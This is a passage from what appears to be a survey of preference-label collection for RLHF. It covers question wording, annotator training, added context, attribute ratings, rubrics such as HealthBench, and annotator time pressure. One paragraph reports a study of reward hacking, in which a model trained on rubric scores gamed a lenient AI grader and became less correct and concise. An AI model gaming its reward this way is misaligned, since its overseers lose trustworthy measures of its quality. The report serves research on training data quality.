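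A developer could collect both ratings and comparisons for a sample of pairs, though these results don't justify doing so for every pair. The sample would show how often equal scores hide a clear preference and how often the winner of a comparison is still a poor response. The developer could also use the sample's ratings to put the comparisons on a meaningful scale. Zhao and colleagues chose a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, fixed their positions on the five-point scale, and used the comparisons to place the other paintings around them. Two statistical methods then gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed paintings.

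## Experiments on question wording, added context and annotator training

Annotators can interpret the same question differently, even when they have the same answer buttons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of getting people to judge by the rule that a training algorithm assumes they use. The 2026 revision reports five experiments with simple grid games, and most of the experiments use a driving game.

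### Two ways to judge a drive

Participants first learned the game by steering a van around practice maps. Each move on ordinary road subtracts 1 point and a coin adds 1. Reaching the goal adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. Participants then compared pairs of short drives, usually three moves long, and said which they preferred.

A three-move drive usually stops before the goal, so it is reasonable to judge it either by the points collected along the way or by how far it fell short of the best possible decisions. The researchers call the first measure partial return and the second regret. In their example, one drive ends with more points and the other shows better decision-making. The distances below are made up. The van starts four moves from the goal. One drive goes the wrong way to pick up a coin, while the other heads for the goal.

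| | Coin drive | Goal drive |
|---|---|---|
| Points collected in three moves | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best score still available afterwards | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| Best possible final score | 41 | 46 |
| Regret (46 minus the line above) | 5 | 0 |

The coin drive wins on points collected and the goal drive wins on regret. Putting these numbers into the formula from the first section gives very different predictions:

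judging by points collected: P(coin drive preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−2 + 3))) = 0.73

judging by regret: P(coin drive preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0 − 5))) = 0.007

Most RLHF research assumes that people judge by points collected. If an annotator sensibly picks the drive that reaches the goal, an algorithm built on this assumption can fit that choice only by giving coins a negative value, so it will learn the wrong reward.

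### Showing the numbers, training people and changing the question

In the first experiment, the screen showed one group the points each drive had collected and another group each drive's regret. A control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers.

The second experiment trained people to follow one of the rules. Participants learned to calculate the quantity, worked through an example and practised with feedback. They also learned what to avoid, such as picking a drive because the van looked likely to score well later. In a follow-up, people received the same training, then judged drives in a different game with a spaceship and new point values.

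In the third experiment, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule that each change was meant to encourage.

| What changed | People per group | Rule encouraged | Control group | Changed group |
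|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39–42 | Points collected | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | 42–43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | Points collected | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Points collected | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | 9 | Points collected | 54.8% | 65.2% |
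| Question only | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had a large effect, but part of it may have arisen because the groups judged different pairs of drives. Pairs in which one drive ended early, at the goal or a sheep, should be easy under either rule. They made up 46% of the pairs for the group shown points collected, 41% for the group shown regret and only 21% for the control group. Even if people always got the easy pairs right, this difference would explain at most about 17 of the 27 percentage points gained by the first group and 11 of the 20 gained by the second, so some real effect seems likely. Developers could not use this method, though, because calculating the numbers requires knowing the reward they are trying to infer from the labels.

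Training worked for both rules in the original game, but in the new game it worked only for points collected, not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game was too tiring. People trained on regret rated themselves worse at the calculation than those trained on points and reported more difficulty focusing (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale), though 2.4 is close to "very easy". Another possible reason is that the control group already matched the regret rule 72.9% of the time, which left less room to improve.

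Changing the question increased the share of choices that matched the points-collected rule by about 10 percentage points, but had no clear effect for regret. A second measure, which also accounts for how strongly the rule favours each drive, improved slightly for the regret question, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, but their significance tests treated each label as an independent observation. If individuals' match rates varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of nine would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the 10-point effect of the question could be due to chance. The researchers also excluded many people for failing a comprehension test or preferring a crash, including 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded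 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

A further experiment shows that the effect of a question's wording is hard to predict. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a bad decision could turn out well, like buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. They asked one group of ten which path reflected better decision-making, and this group's choices matched the regret rule slightly less often than the control group's (61.2% against 65.9%). They asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to where the van ended up. On the researchers' other measure, this question made choices fit the regret rule significantly better, which was the result they had wanted from the first group.

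Labels that follow the intended rule can still be poor training data. When the researchers fitted rewards to the choices of people trained to judge drives by points collected, a driver trained on those rewards often performed badly. If two drives are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every move changes both totals equally, so comparing them can't show whether moving earns or loses points. If the fitted reward wrongly gives points for moving, the driver can keep collecting them by never finishing. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one drive reached the goal early improved the results, so the choice of pairs had been part of the problem.

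### Does training measure a preference or make one?

If annotators are taught which rule to follow, their labels may reflect the training more than their own preferences. Instructions to reward hedging raise the same problem.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change only how people turn their underlying reward into choices, not the reward itself. Similarly, a voter who ranks all the candidates instead of marking one fills in a different ballot but may hold the same political views.

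This answer is convincing for the driving game. The researchers told everyone what coins, sheep and the goal were worth, and tested whether they understood. They also considered whether training had taught people more about the points. If it had, one group's choices should have fitted both rules best, but in the original game each group's choices fitted its own rule best.

In ordinary labelling, however, nobody gives annotators a table of points. The underlying reward is whatever they value in a reply, and the developer collects labels to find out what that is. An experiment that gives people the points can't show that training leaves their own values unchanged. And if an annotator has no settled view on how much sympathy a panicking presenter should get, there may be no underlying reward to preserve. A lesson on weighing sympathy against practical advice would then help create the preference.

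Training can change people's labels without their agreeing with the rule they were taught. After the training experiment, people taught to judge by points collected rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those taught regret. In the new game, people trained on points gave their rule only 4.8, yet 86.3% of their choices followed it. Their preferences may not have changed, because the researchers had also changed the question for trained groups. Those trained on points said which path had the "highest score so far", not which they preferred, so they could answer correctly while thinking the other path was better.

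So the training may have led annotators to calculate scores accurately without changing what they wanted. The resulting labels are useful for an algorithm that requires data on which drive scored higher, but it would be misleading for the developer to describe them as what people prefer.

The best argument for training annotators is that untrained annotators don't give neutral labels either. When control groups were asked which path they preferred, their answers matched the regret rule more often than the points rule, so an algorithm built on the assumption that they were judging by points would have misinterpreted them. Telling annotators how the algorithm will interpret their answers can be as harmless as telling survey respondents whether "income" means before or after tax, but it is harder to defend when the explanation also tells them what to value.

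Researchers can test whether training has changed more than how annotators judge fragments by asking a trained group and an untrained group to compare complete drives, which start from the same place and run to the end of the game. As long as moves have predictable results, points collected and regret rank such drives the same way, so the two groups should make similar choices if training has changed only how they judge fragments. If their choices differ, the training has probably affected what they value or how well they understand the game. A chatbot developer could try something similar by asking both groups to compare complete conversations.

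### Why the two rules agree on single replies

Developers usually train chatbots on comparisons of single replies, and treat each reply as one complete decision. Regret and reward then give identical predictions. If the best possible reply to a prompt would earn a reward of V, the regret of reply A is V − r_A and the regret of reply B is V − r_B. The difference between them is

(V − r_B) − (V − r_A) = r_A − r_B

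The unknown V cancels, which leaves the same reward gap that the standard formula uses. So a shift from one rule to the other in the driving game is no reason to expect the same wording to change labels for single replies.

The distinction also applies when a reply is one step in a longer exchange. Suppose the chatbot responds to the panicking presenter by asking what the talk is about. An annotator who judges only what the user has gained so far will mark this down because it contains no advice, while one who considers where the conversation is heading may think it the best possible start. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for tasks with many steps like this, where the question "Which reply is better?" leaves annotators to decide how far ahead to look.

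### Supplying what a vague request leaves out

Annotators judging the same reply may imagine different users when a request is as vague as "Is coffee good for you?" *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of giving everyone the same details. AI models wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each request, such as whether the user has high blood pressure, and an AI model picked the answers.

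Human annotators compared responses from three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the annotators had the added context. In the second, only the annotators had it, so the responses stayed the same. In the third, the models also had it when writing their responses. Each condition used 100 requests per pair of models, with three annotators per request. The table shows the percentage of requests each model won, excluding ties and requests without a majority verdict.

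| Models compared | No context | Annotators only | Annotators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

Giving context only to the annotators never changed which model won. Giving it to the models as well changed the winner for two of the three pairs, but it also changed the responses being compared. Those reversals reflect differences in how well the models used the context, not instrument effects.

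Context also seemed to affect the Claude–Llama comparison in another way. Ties rose from 3 of 80 requests to 15 of 85 when the responses stayed the same, which is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps annotators who had been choosing on style found that both responses ignored the user's situation. Consistent with this, Malaviya and colleagues report that people and AI judges gave reasons such as style, tone or length 5 to 7 percentage points less often when they had context. But ties did not rise similarly for GPT-4o and Gemini.

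Annotators also agreed slightly more when they had context. Without it, an average of 68% to 74% sided with the majority. With context, this share rose by 1.5 to 5.1 percentage points for the same responses, though none of the increases was statistically significant. Three people choosing at random among A, B and a tie would average 63% on this measure.

Annotators who were given context also had to check whether each response met every detail in it before giving an overall preference. Any checklist that made them read more carefully might have produced a similar improvement. A developer could separate the effect of the context from that of the checks by showing some annotators the context without the checks.

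AI judges reacted more strongly than people did. With the responses unchanged, adding context reversed the winner in all three comparisons, although one had been almost even. The judges were also newly instructed to choose the response that incorporated more of the context. A developer who tested this change only on AI judges would have greatly overestimated its effect on people.

Supplying context also means the developer, rather than the annotator, decides who the user is. A cautious answer about coffee should win if the invented user has high blood pressure, but it may lose if the user is healthy. Labels collected for one invented user would be a poor guide to what most people who ask the question need. Showing different annotators different plausible users, and recording which user each label refers to, would show how the preferred answer varies with the user.

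### Telling annotators about an advertisement

A single added word can also change which response people prefer. In *LLMAdBench*, 12 students and researchers compared chatbot replies that contained the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. The study covered 258 conversations. Annotators judged every pair of positions twice, once with the advertisement marked "Sponsored" and once without the mark.

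Without the mark, the late position did best on overall preference, with a score of 0.352 against 0.281 for the end. With the mark, the end did best, with 0.364 against 0.252. The four scores add up to one, and dividing one position's score by the sum of two gives its expected share of wins between them, leaving aside ties and the order of presentation:

late beats end, no mark: 0.352 / (0.352 + 0.281) = 56%

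late beats end, marked: 0.252 / (0.252 + 0.364) = 41%

Readers can mistake an unmarked recommendation for part of the answer, but a marked one in the same place obviously interrupts it. A developer who collected labels without the mark and then launched a chatbot that showed it would put advertisements in the wrong place.

It is debatable whether this is an instrument effect, because the mark appeared inside the reply and so changed the item being judged. A cleaner test would leave the reply unchanged and use the instructions to tell annotators about the advertisement. The benchmark also did not compare marked replies with unmarked ones, so it can't show whether people like a reply less when they know it contains an advertisement, only that their preferred position changes.

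### Telling annotators that their answers will train an AI

Annotators may also answer differently if they know what the labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite papers from 2024 and 2025 by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, who found that people often change their answers when they believe they are shaping a learning system. Sometimes they override their own judgment to teach the system a norm they think it should follow.

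For example, an annotator might enjoy a sarcastic reply but choose the polite one because they think a chatbot should be polite. The label would sincerely reflect how they think AI should behave but poorly predict what they would enjoy reading. It would suit a developer who is deciding how a model should behave more than one who is predicting what people will enjoy. A company that tells hired annotators their labels will train a model, but casually asks its users "Which answer do you prefer?", may get different labels from the two groups even if their tastes are the same.

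Annotators can change their answers without being taught how to judge, which complicates the objection to training them. Hiding the task's purpose from them might produce labels closer to their everyday reactions, but it would also deny them a say in what they are helping to build.

### Two questions about the same pairs

The question can determine which answer wins when it changes what annotators are judging. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people from a university 400 pairs of answers, one from an AI and one from a real user of a question-and-answer or discussion site. Everyone judged every pair twice, choosing which answer looked more like the work of a real user of the site and which they would prefer to "like or endorse".

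| How the AI answer was written | Pairs | AI answer looked more human | People preferred the AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 134 | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| With a real answer as an example | 134 | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Rewritten to cut excessive explanation | 132 | 31.1% | 67.4% |

The percentages are shares of pairs, with the verdict on each pair decided by majority vote. For answers written directly, the majority gave opposite verdicts on the two questions in 56.7% of pairs. A developer who asked only one question would train a model away from these AI answers if it was the first, and towards them if it was the second.

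The two verdicts can both be right, because people can recognise an answer as artificial and still like it. In the driving experiment, by contrast, the researchers tried to change the standard behind an otherwise similar choice. A word like "natural" is risky for developers because one annotator may take it to mean "written by a person" and another "pleasant to read".

Both questions were on the same page, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one could have influenced the other. Someone who had just identified an answer as artificial might have become less willing to endorse it, or taken the second question as an invitation to give a different answer. Giving each question to a separate group would avoid this, though the shared page alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

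In *LLMAdBench*, too, the same annotators judged the same replies differently depending on the question. When the advertisement was unmarked, they preferred it late in the reply overall, but said they would be more likely to click on it at the end. The scores for clicking were 0.325 for the end and 0.199 for the late position, so the end would win about 62% of those comparisons. The dataset could therefore be used to support the late position for users and the end for advertisers.

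## Evidence on rating separate attributes and using rubrics

When one question leaves annotators free to judge by different standards, a developer can ask about each standard separately. Annotators might score every response on the same short list of attributes, or say whether it breaks a particular rule, as DeepMind's annotators did for Sparrow. Someone can also write a rubric for each prompt, listing what a good answer would contain. In every case, someone has to choose the attributes, rules or rubric items and decide how to combine the answers into one score.

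### Five attributes for every response

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use a fixed list of attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators scored responses from 0 to 4 on each attribute, following guidelines that defined every level of each scale. Only one person scored each response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three annotators per response, and added two more when the first three were more than two points apart on helpfulness. The table shows annotator agreement at each stage, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

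| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| After improvements | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Final dataset | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The improvements included clearer guidance on edge cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns in the conversation. But NVIDIA and its vendor also kept only the three annotators who agreed most, dropped people who often disagreed with others, and then removed about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness scores were still too far apart. In all, they discarded about half of the annotations. Discarding disagreement raises agreement even if no one judges better, so we can't tell from the table how much the clearer guidance helped.

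Agreement on coherence may have stayed low because nearly every response was coherent. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, and when almost every item gets the same score, most of the agreement counts as chance under kappa.

Annotators may also not judge attributes independently when they score them separately. Helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94. Some correlation is expected because a wrong answer is rarely helpful, but 0.94 is suspiciously high. By the formula for averaging people's scores in the section on response formats, the average score of three annotators who agree at 0.79 has a reliability of about 0.92. If their errors on the two attributes were unrelated, the correlation could hardly exceed 0.92. This rough calculation suggests that annotators let an overall impression of the response affect both scores, which psychologists call a halo effect.

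### Criteria written for one prompt

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has a different list of criteria for every prompt. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese medical benchmark, reports a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

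*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes how responses are scored. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an AI grader decides, yes or no, whether the response meets it. A program adds up the points for the criteria met, divides by the maximum possible score, and averages the results over all conversations. For a criterion with negative points, "yes" means that the response did the bad thing the criterion describes. The grading prompt, reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), includes a warning not to reverse this.

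Here is a made-up rubric for the earlier reply that recommended oregano and clove oil for a kidney infection:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to see a doctor promptly | +10 | No |
| Asks about fever or pregnancy | +6 | No |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes |
| Presents essential oils as a treatment | −8 | Yes |

score = (4 − 8) / (10 + 6 + 4) = −20%

If the reply had still recommended the oils but also told the user to see a doctor, it would have scored (14 − 8) / 20 = 30%. Under this kind of scoring, points for strengths can offset the penalty for a dangerous mistake.

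Physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and any two of them disagreed about 22% of the time. That sounds low, but 77% of all answers were "yes", so even unrelated answers would often match:

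chance that two unrelated answers differ: 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354

agreement beyond chance: 1 − 0.22 / 0.354 = 0.38

This level of agreement is no better than that of HelpSteer2's first helpfulness labels, although the two scales differ too much for a close comparison. The analysis also covers only 34 general criteria that OpenAI applied across many conversations. Physicians might agree more about a criterion written for a single conversation, such as whether the reply mentions a particular drug.

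Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The effect of missing context fits Malaviya and colleagues' finding that annotators agreed slightly more when they had details about the user. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not identify a cause for most of the rest.

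GPT-4.1, HealthBench's AI grader, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. It scored 0.709 in OpenAI's test, where 1 is perfect, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of the same data and got 0.707. The grader is therefore consistent, but it can't judge a disputed criterion more reliably than the physicians it is supposed to match.

### Do rubrics train better models?

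*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics as a source of rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. In the comparison below, GPT-4o-mini always gave a single overall score from 1 to 10, but the information it received before scoring varied. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

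| What the AI judge saw with the response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics clearly helped a judge that otherwise had no guidance. A reference answer also helped, and it did as well as a rubric written without access to a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference answer, but the difference in their results is only 0.3 points.

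HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which also favours models trained with rubrics. In a separate experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with no rubric, the rubric-trained model scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on unaided overall scores. This suggests that part of the gain carries over to tests that don't use rubrics. In the same set of experiments, using one generic list for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", worked less well than writing rubrics for each prompt.

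In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for false gains. When GPT-4o-mini scored replies to medical questions during training, three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early on and 65% by the end. A common error was giving full credit to a reply that met only half of a criterion, such as one that named the drug but didn't warn about alcohol when the criterion required both. With a stronger scorer, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

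Even with the stronger scorer, the result depended on whether the judges had the rubric. When they compared the model before and after training, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

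Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by focusing much more on what to include than on what to avoid. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that a response could meet by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. For the criteria written by HealthBench's physicians, the share was 76.1%. Listing five facts that an answer about kidney infections should mention is much easier than listing every way it could ramble or mislead. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the weights and retraining.

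These results resemble Bansal and colleagues' finding that systems trained on ratings or rankings each did better when people judged them in the format used for their training. Both rubric studies used AI models as judges, and neither compared rubrics with human preference labels. They therefore show that a rubric can improve on an AI judge's unaided score, but not whether it improves on asking people which response they prefer.

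### How the length of the list changes the winner

Clemen's warning that splitting an attribute tends to raise its total weight has experimental support. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, which the researchers had broken down into three to six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were broken down in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from overall judgments.

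Suppose response A is more correct and response B is better written:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | 3 |
| Style | 2 | 3.5 |
| Average, with style as one item | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Average, with style as three items | 2.75 | 3.38 |

In the last row, the designer has replaced "style" with "tone", "clarity" and "formatting", and each response gets its old style score on all three. A's average is now (5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.75, and B's is (3 + 3.5 + 3.5 + 3.5) / 4 = 3.38. Correctness has fallen from half of the total to a quarter, and A wins only if correctness has more than 43% of the weight. Splitting style into just two items would also have reversed the result, because correctness would then have a third of the weight.

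When a program gives every item equal weight, the reversal can occur without human bias. The same problem arises if two items measure nearly the same thing. A plain average of HelpSteer2's five attributes would count correctness almost twice, because helpfulness and correctness scores are so closely correlated.

Later researchers dispute how general the human bias is. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that averages over large groups don't describe individuals. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight, and suggests that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, not how much more one matters than another. The first objection matters less for RLHF than for a manager making one decision, because a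 reward model learns from the labels of the whole group. The second makes it harder to correct the weights afterwards. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a model for correcting them, but *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) lists the tendency towards equal weights among the biases that are hard to correct.

The order in which attributes are listed can matter too. Weingarten and Hutchinson, in *The Effect of Salience on Valuation*, asked 774 people what they would pay for cars, phone plans or Disney holidays, each described by four attributes. Different people saw the attributes in different orders, so no attribute was always at the top. The table shows how much an attribute in each position added to the price, as a percentage of the average price.

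| Position in the list | Everyone | People not told to focus on the last attribute |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.70 | 5.98 |
| Second | 4.65 | 4.81 |
| Third | 3.79 | 4.00 |
| Fourth | 5.28 | 3.94 |

Weingarten and Hutchinson conclude that attributes at the top and bottom count for more. The advantage of the top position is convincing, but that of the bottom comes largely from the half of participants whom the experiment had steered towards the last attribute. Among the other participants, the last attribute counted least in this round. In a later round it counted for more than the third attribute (3.88 against 2.75) but less than the first two.

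If the same applies to labelling, the attribute a developer lists first will influence the overall judgment too much. Showing the attributes in a different random order to each annotator would spread that advantage evenly, though the screen would be slightly less familiar.

### What people mean by "truthful"

A well-balanced list still won't work as intended if annotators interpret its words differently. In the PRISM survey, 1,500 people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

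Most of these people asked only for facts or accuracy, but those who gave more detail wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to consider "all sides" and let users decide. Others wanted it to rely on experts and reputable sources, or on methods such as peer review. Many asked it to admit when it was unsure, and some wanted true statements even if they were unpopular. *PRISM-X* (2026) similarly sorts people's requests into groups for factual truth, honesty, admitting uncertainty and presenting several viewpoints.

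Suppose a user asks whether a glass of wine a day is harmful. One reply gives the position of the main health bodies and cites them, while another sets out the evidence on both sides. Two careful annotators could give opposite scores for truthfulness even if they agree on the facts. The developer would see low agreement and might discard the item or retrain one of the annotators.

It is unclear how often this happens, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many people held each view. Someone who wrote only "be accurate" may also have no particular theory of truth. Respondents wrote about 40 words on average, so many may have mentioned only part of a broader view. Sorting the answers also required interpretation, and two human coders reached a kappa of only 0.49 across all the values.

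For some attributes, people disagree about whether more is better. Among those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. HelpSteer sensibly uses its verbosity score to record how wordy a response is, and the developer decides separately how wordy the model should be.

Replacing "truthful" with narrower items, such as "cites a source for its main claim" and "says what is uncertain", would make the scores easier to interpret. It would also turn one item into several, which would give truthfulness more influence if a developer weights all items equally. Respondents also attached conditions to their requests, such as avoiding abusive language "unless expressly requested". A rubric for a single prompt can account for such a condition, but a fixed attribute can do so only if its definition mentions the condition.

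### Minimum requirements first, overall quality second

Developers can use attribute scores without adding them all together. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage procedure for the AI search feature of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Annotators first score each answer by itself on minimum requirements, including factual grounding, safety and format. They then judge side by side which answer is better overall.

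Some annotators score blind, seeing only the query and the answer, as a user would. Others also see an AI judge's reasoning and the evidence it cites, which helps them catch errors that look plausible but could lead them to trust the judge too much. Senior experts settle the cases where the blind and assisted scores differ.

RedNote uses the results to calibrate AI judges, whose scores then train the search model. The training reward multiplies an answer's usefulness by a "gate" that depends on the minimum requirements. If each of m requirements has a score s between 0 and 1, the gate is

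gate = [(s₁ + 0.01)/1.01 × … × (s_m + 0.01)/1.01]^(1/m)

The gate is 1 for an answer that meets every requirement and 0.21 for an answer that completely fails one of three. The score is the gate multiplied by usefulness, so a very useful answer (0.9) with one such failure scores 0.19, while a less useful answer (0.5) that meets all three requirements scores 0.50. Under a weighted sum, with half the weight on the average of the requirements and half on usefulness, the answer with the failure would score higher, at 0.78 to 0.75.

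However, Wu and colleagues list nine minimum requirements, and completely failing one of them leaves a gate of 0.60. The very useful answer then gets 0.54 and scores higher than the duller one. The length of the list therefore matters here too, because each added requirement weakens the penalty for failing any of the others.

Other systems are stricter. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), one confirmed serious fault cancels the credit for everything else, and *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a response that meets too few of its 30 criteria. A strict veto makes a single mistaken verdict very damaging. If nine separate checks each wrongly failed a good answer 5% of the time, 37% of good answers would lose all their credit.

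Wu and colleagues compared a model trained with the gate to one trained with a weighted sum. The gated model did better on most measures, including avoiding made-up claims (0.984 against 0.971) and usability (0.910 against 0.860), although the scores came from the same reward system used to train it. In a live test, RedNote's users repeated their searches 2.81% less often than with the earlier production model. This result supports the system as a whole, but it is weak evidence for the gate because the earlier model had not used reinforcement learning.

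None of these comparisons isolates the effect of question order. Scoring factual grounding first may remind annotators to check it, or it may lead them to give it more weight in their overall choice than users would. A developer could test whether scoring grounding first changes the overall choice by asking some annotators for only the overall comparison.

### What a list adds and what it leaves out

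A list of criteria can direct annotators' attention to things they would otherwise neglect. Anthropic's workers in 2022 often preferred responses with broken links, and a criterion about working links would at least have given them a reason to click. Like written instructions, a list also gives critics something specific to dispute, such as the number of points assigned to a HealthBench criterion.

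However, the author of a rubric makes many of the value judgments before annotators start work. In the kidney infection rubric above, seeing a doctor counts for two and a half times as much as plain language, and annotators who only tick "met" or "not met" cannot object to that weighting. This is acceptable when the author is a physician and the question is medical, but harder to justify when a developer writes a rubric for humour or political balance.

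Qualities that raters are not asked about can still influence their labels. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 1,396 PRISM participants, who said how much seven attributes mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. The survey did not ask about length, formatting or refusals. Among responses to the same prompt, these features were at least as closely related to the ratings as text-based measures of the attributes it did ask about.

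The result doesn't prove that people valued length for its own sake, because those measures were fairly crude and readers may have taken length as a sign that an answer was informative. Their stated priorities still had some meaning, since people who gave an attribute high priority tended to favour models that other participants considered strong on it.

Asking annotators for their reasons may not reveal the missing qualities. When Wang and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons HelpSteer2 annotators gave for their preferences, 90.1% mentioned qualities close to the dataset's attributes, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The researchers took this as evidence that annotators had focused on substance, as instructed. But people who have just scored five attributes may use them to explain their choice even if something else swayed them.

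Free comments about what to change may be more useful. Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Their scores for the seven listed attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length. Written comments can therefore reveal a preference that the designer forgot to ask about, provided someone reads them and adds a suitable item to the list.

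## Evidence on time pressure and fatigue

A criterion about working links is useful only if annotators have time to click on them. Time pressure could make annotators choose the worse response by mistake more often. It could also lead them to judge by qualities they can see quickly, such as length, fluency and formatting, and neglect those that take longer to check, such as accuracy. The second effect is more serious because it can train a reward model to score the worse response higher.

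### Stopping with less evidence

Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, and Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply a simple version of it to preference labels. The annotator keeps a running tally of evidence that starts at zero. It wobbles at random but drifts towards the better response at an average rate v. If the tally reaches a, the annotator picks the better response, and if it reaches −a, the worse one. A large v means the difference is easy to see, and a large a means the annotator wants a lot of evidence before answering. When the wobble has a variance of 1 per unit of time,

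P(better response chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = a × tanh(av) / v

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A time limit or payment per task presumably lowers a, because the annotator settles for less evidence. Tiredness might instead lower v, because the annotator takes in less from each sentence.

| Annotator | v | a | Picks the better response | Average decision time |
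|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 1.91 |
| Hurried | 0.5 | 0.75 | 68% | 0.54 |
| Tired | 0.25 | 1.5 | 68% | 2.15 |

P follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward gap of 2av, so halving a halves the gap a developer would fit, from 1.5 to 0.75, even though the responses haven't changed.

### When the ranking survives

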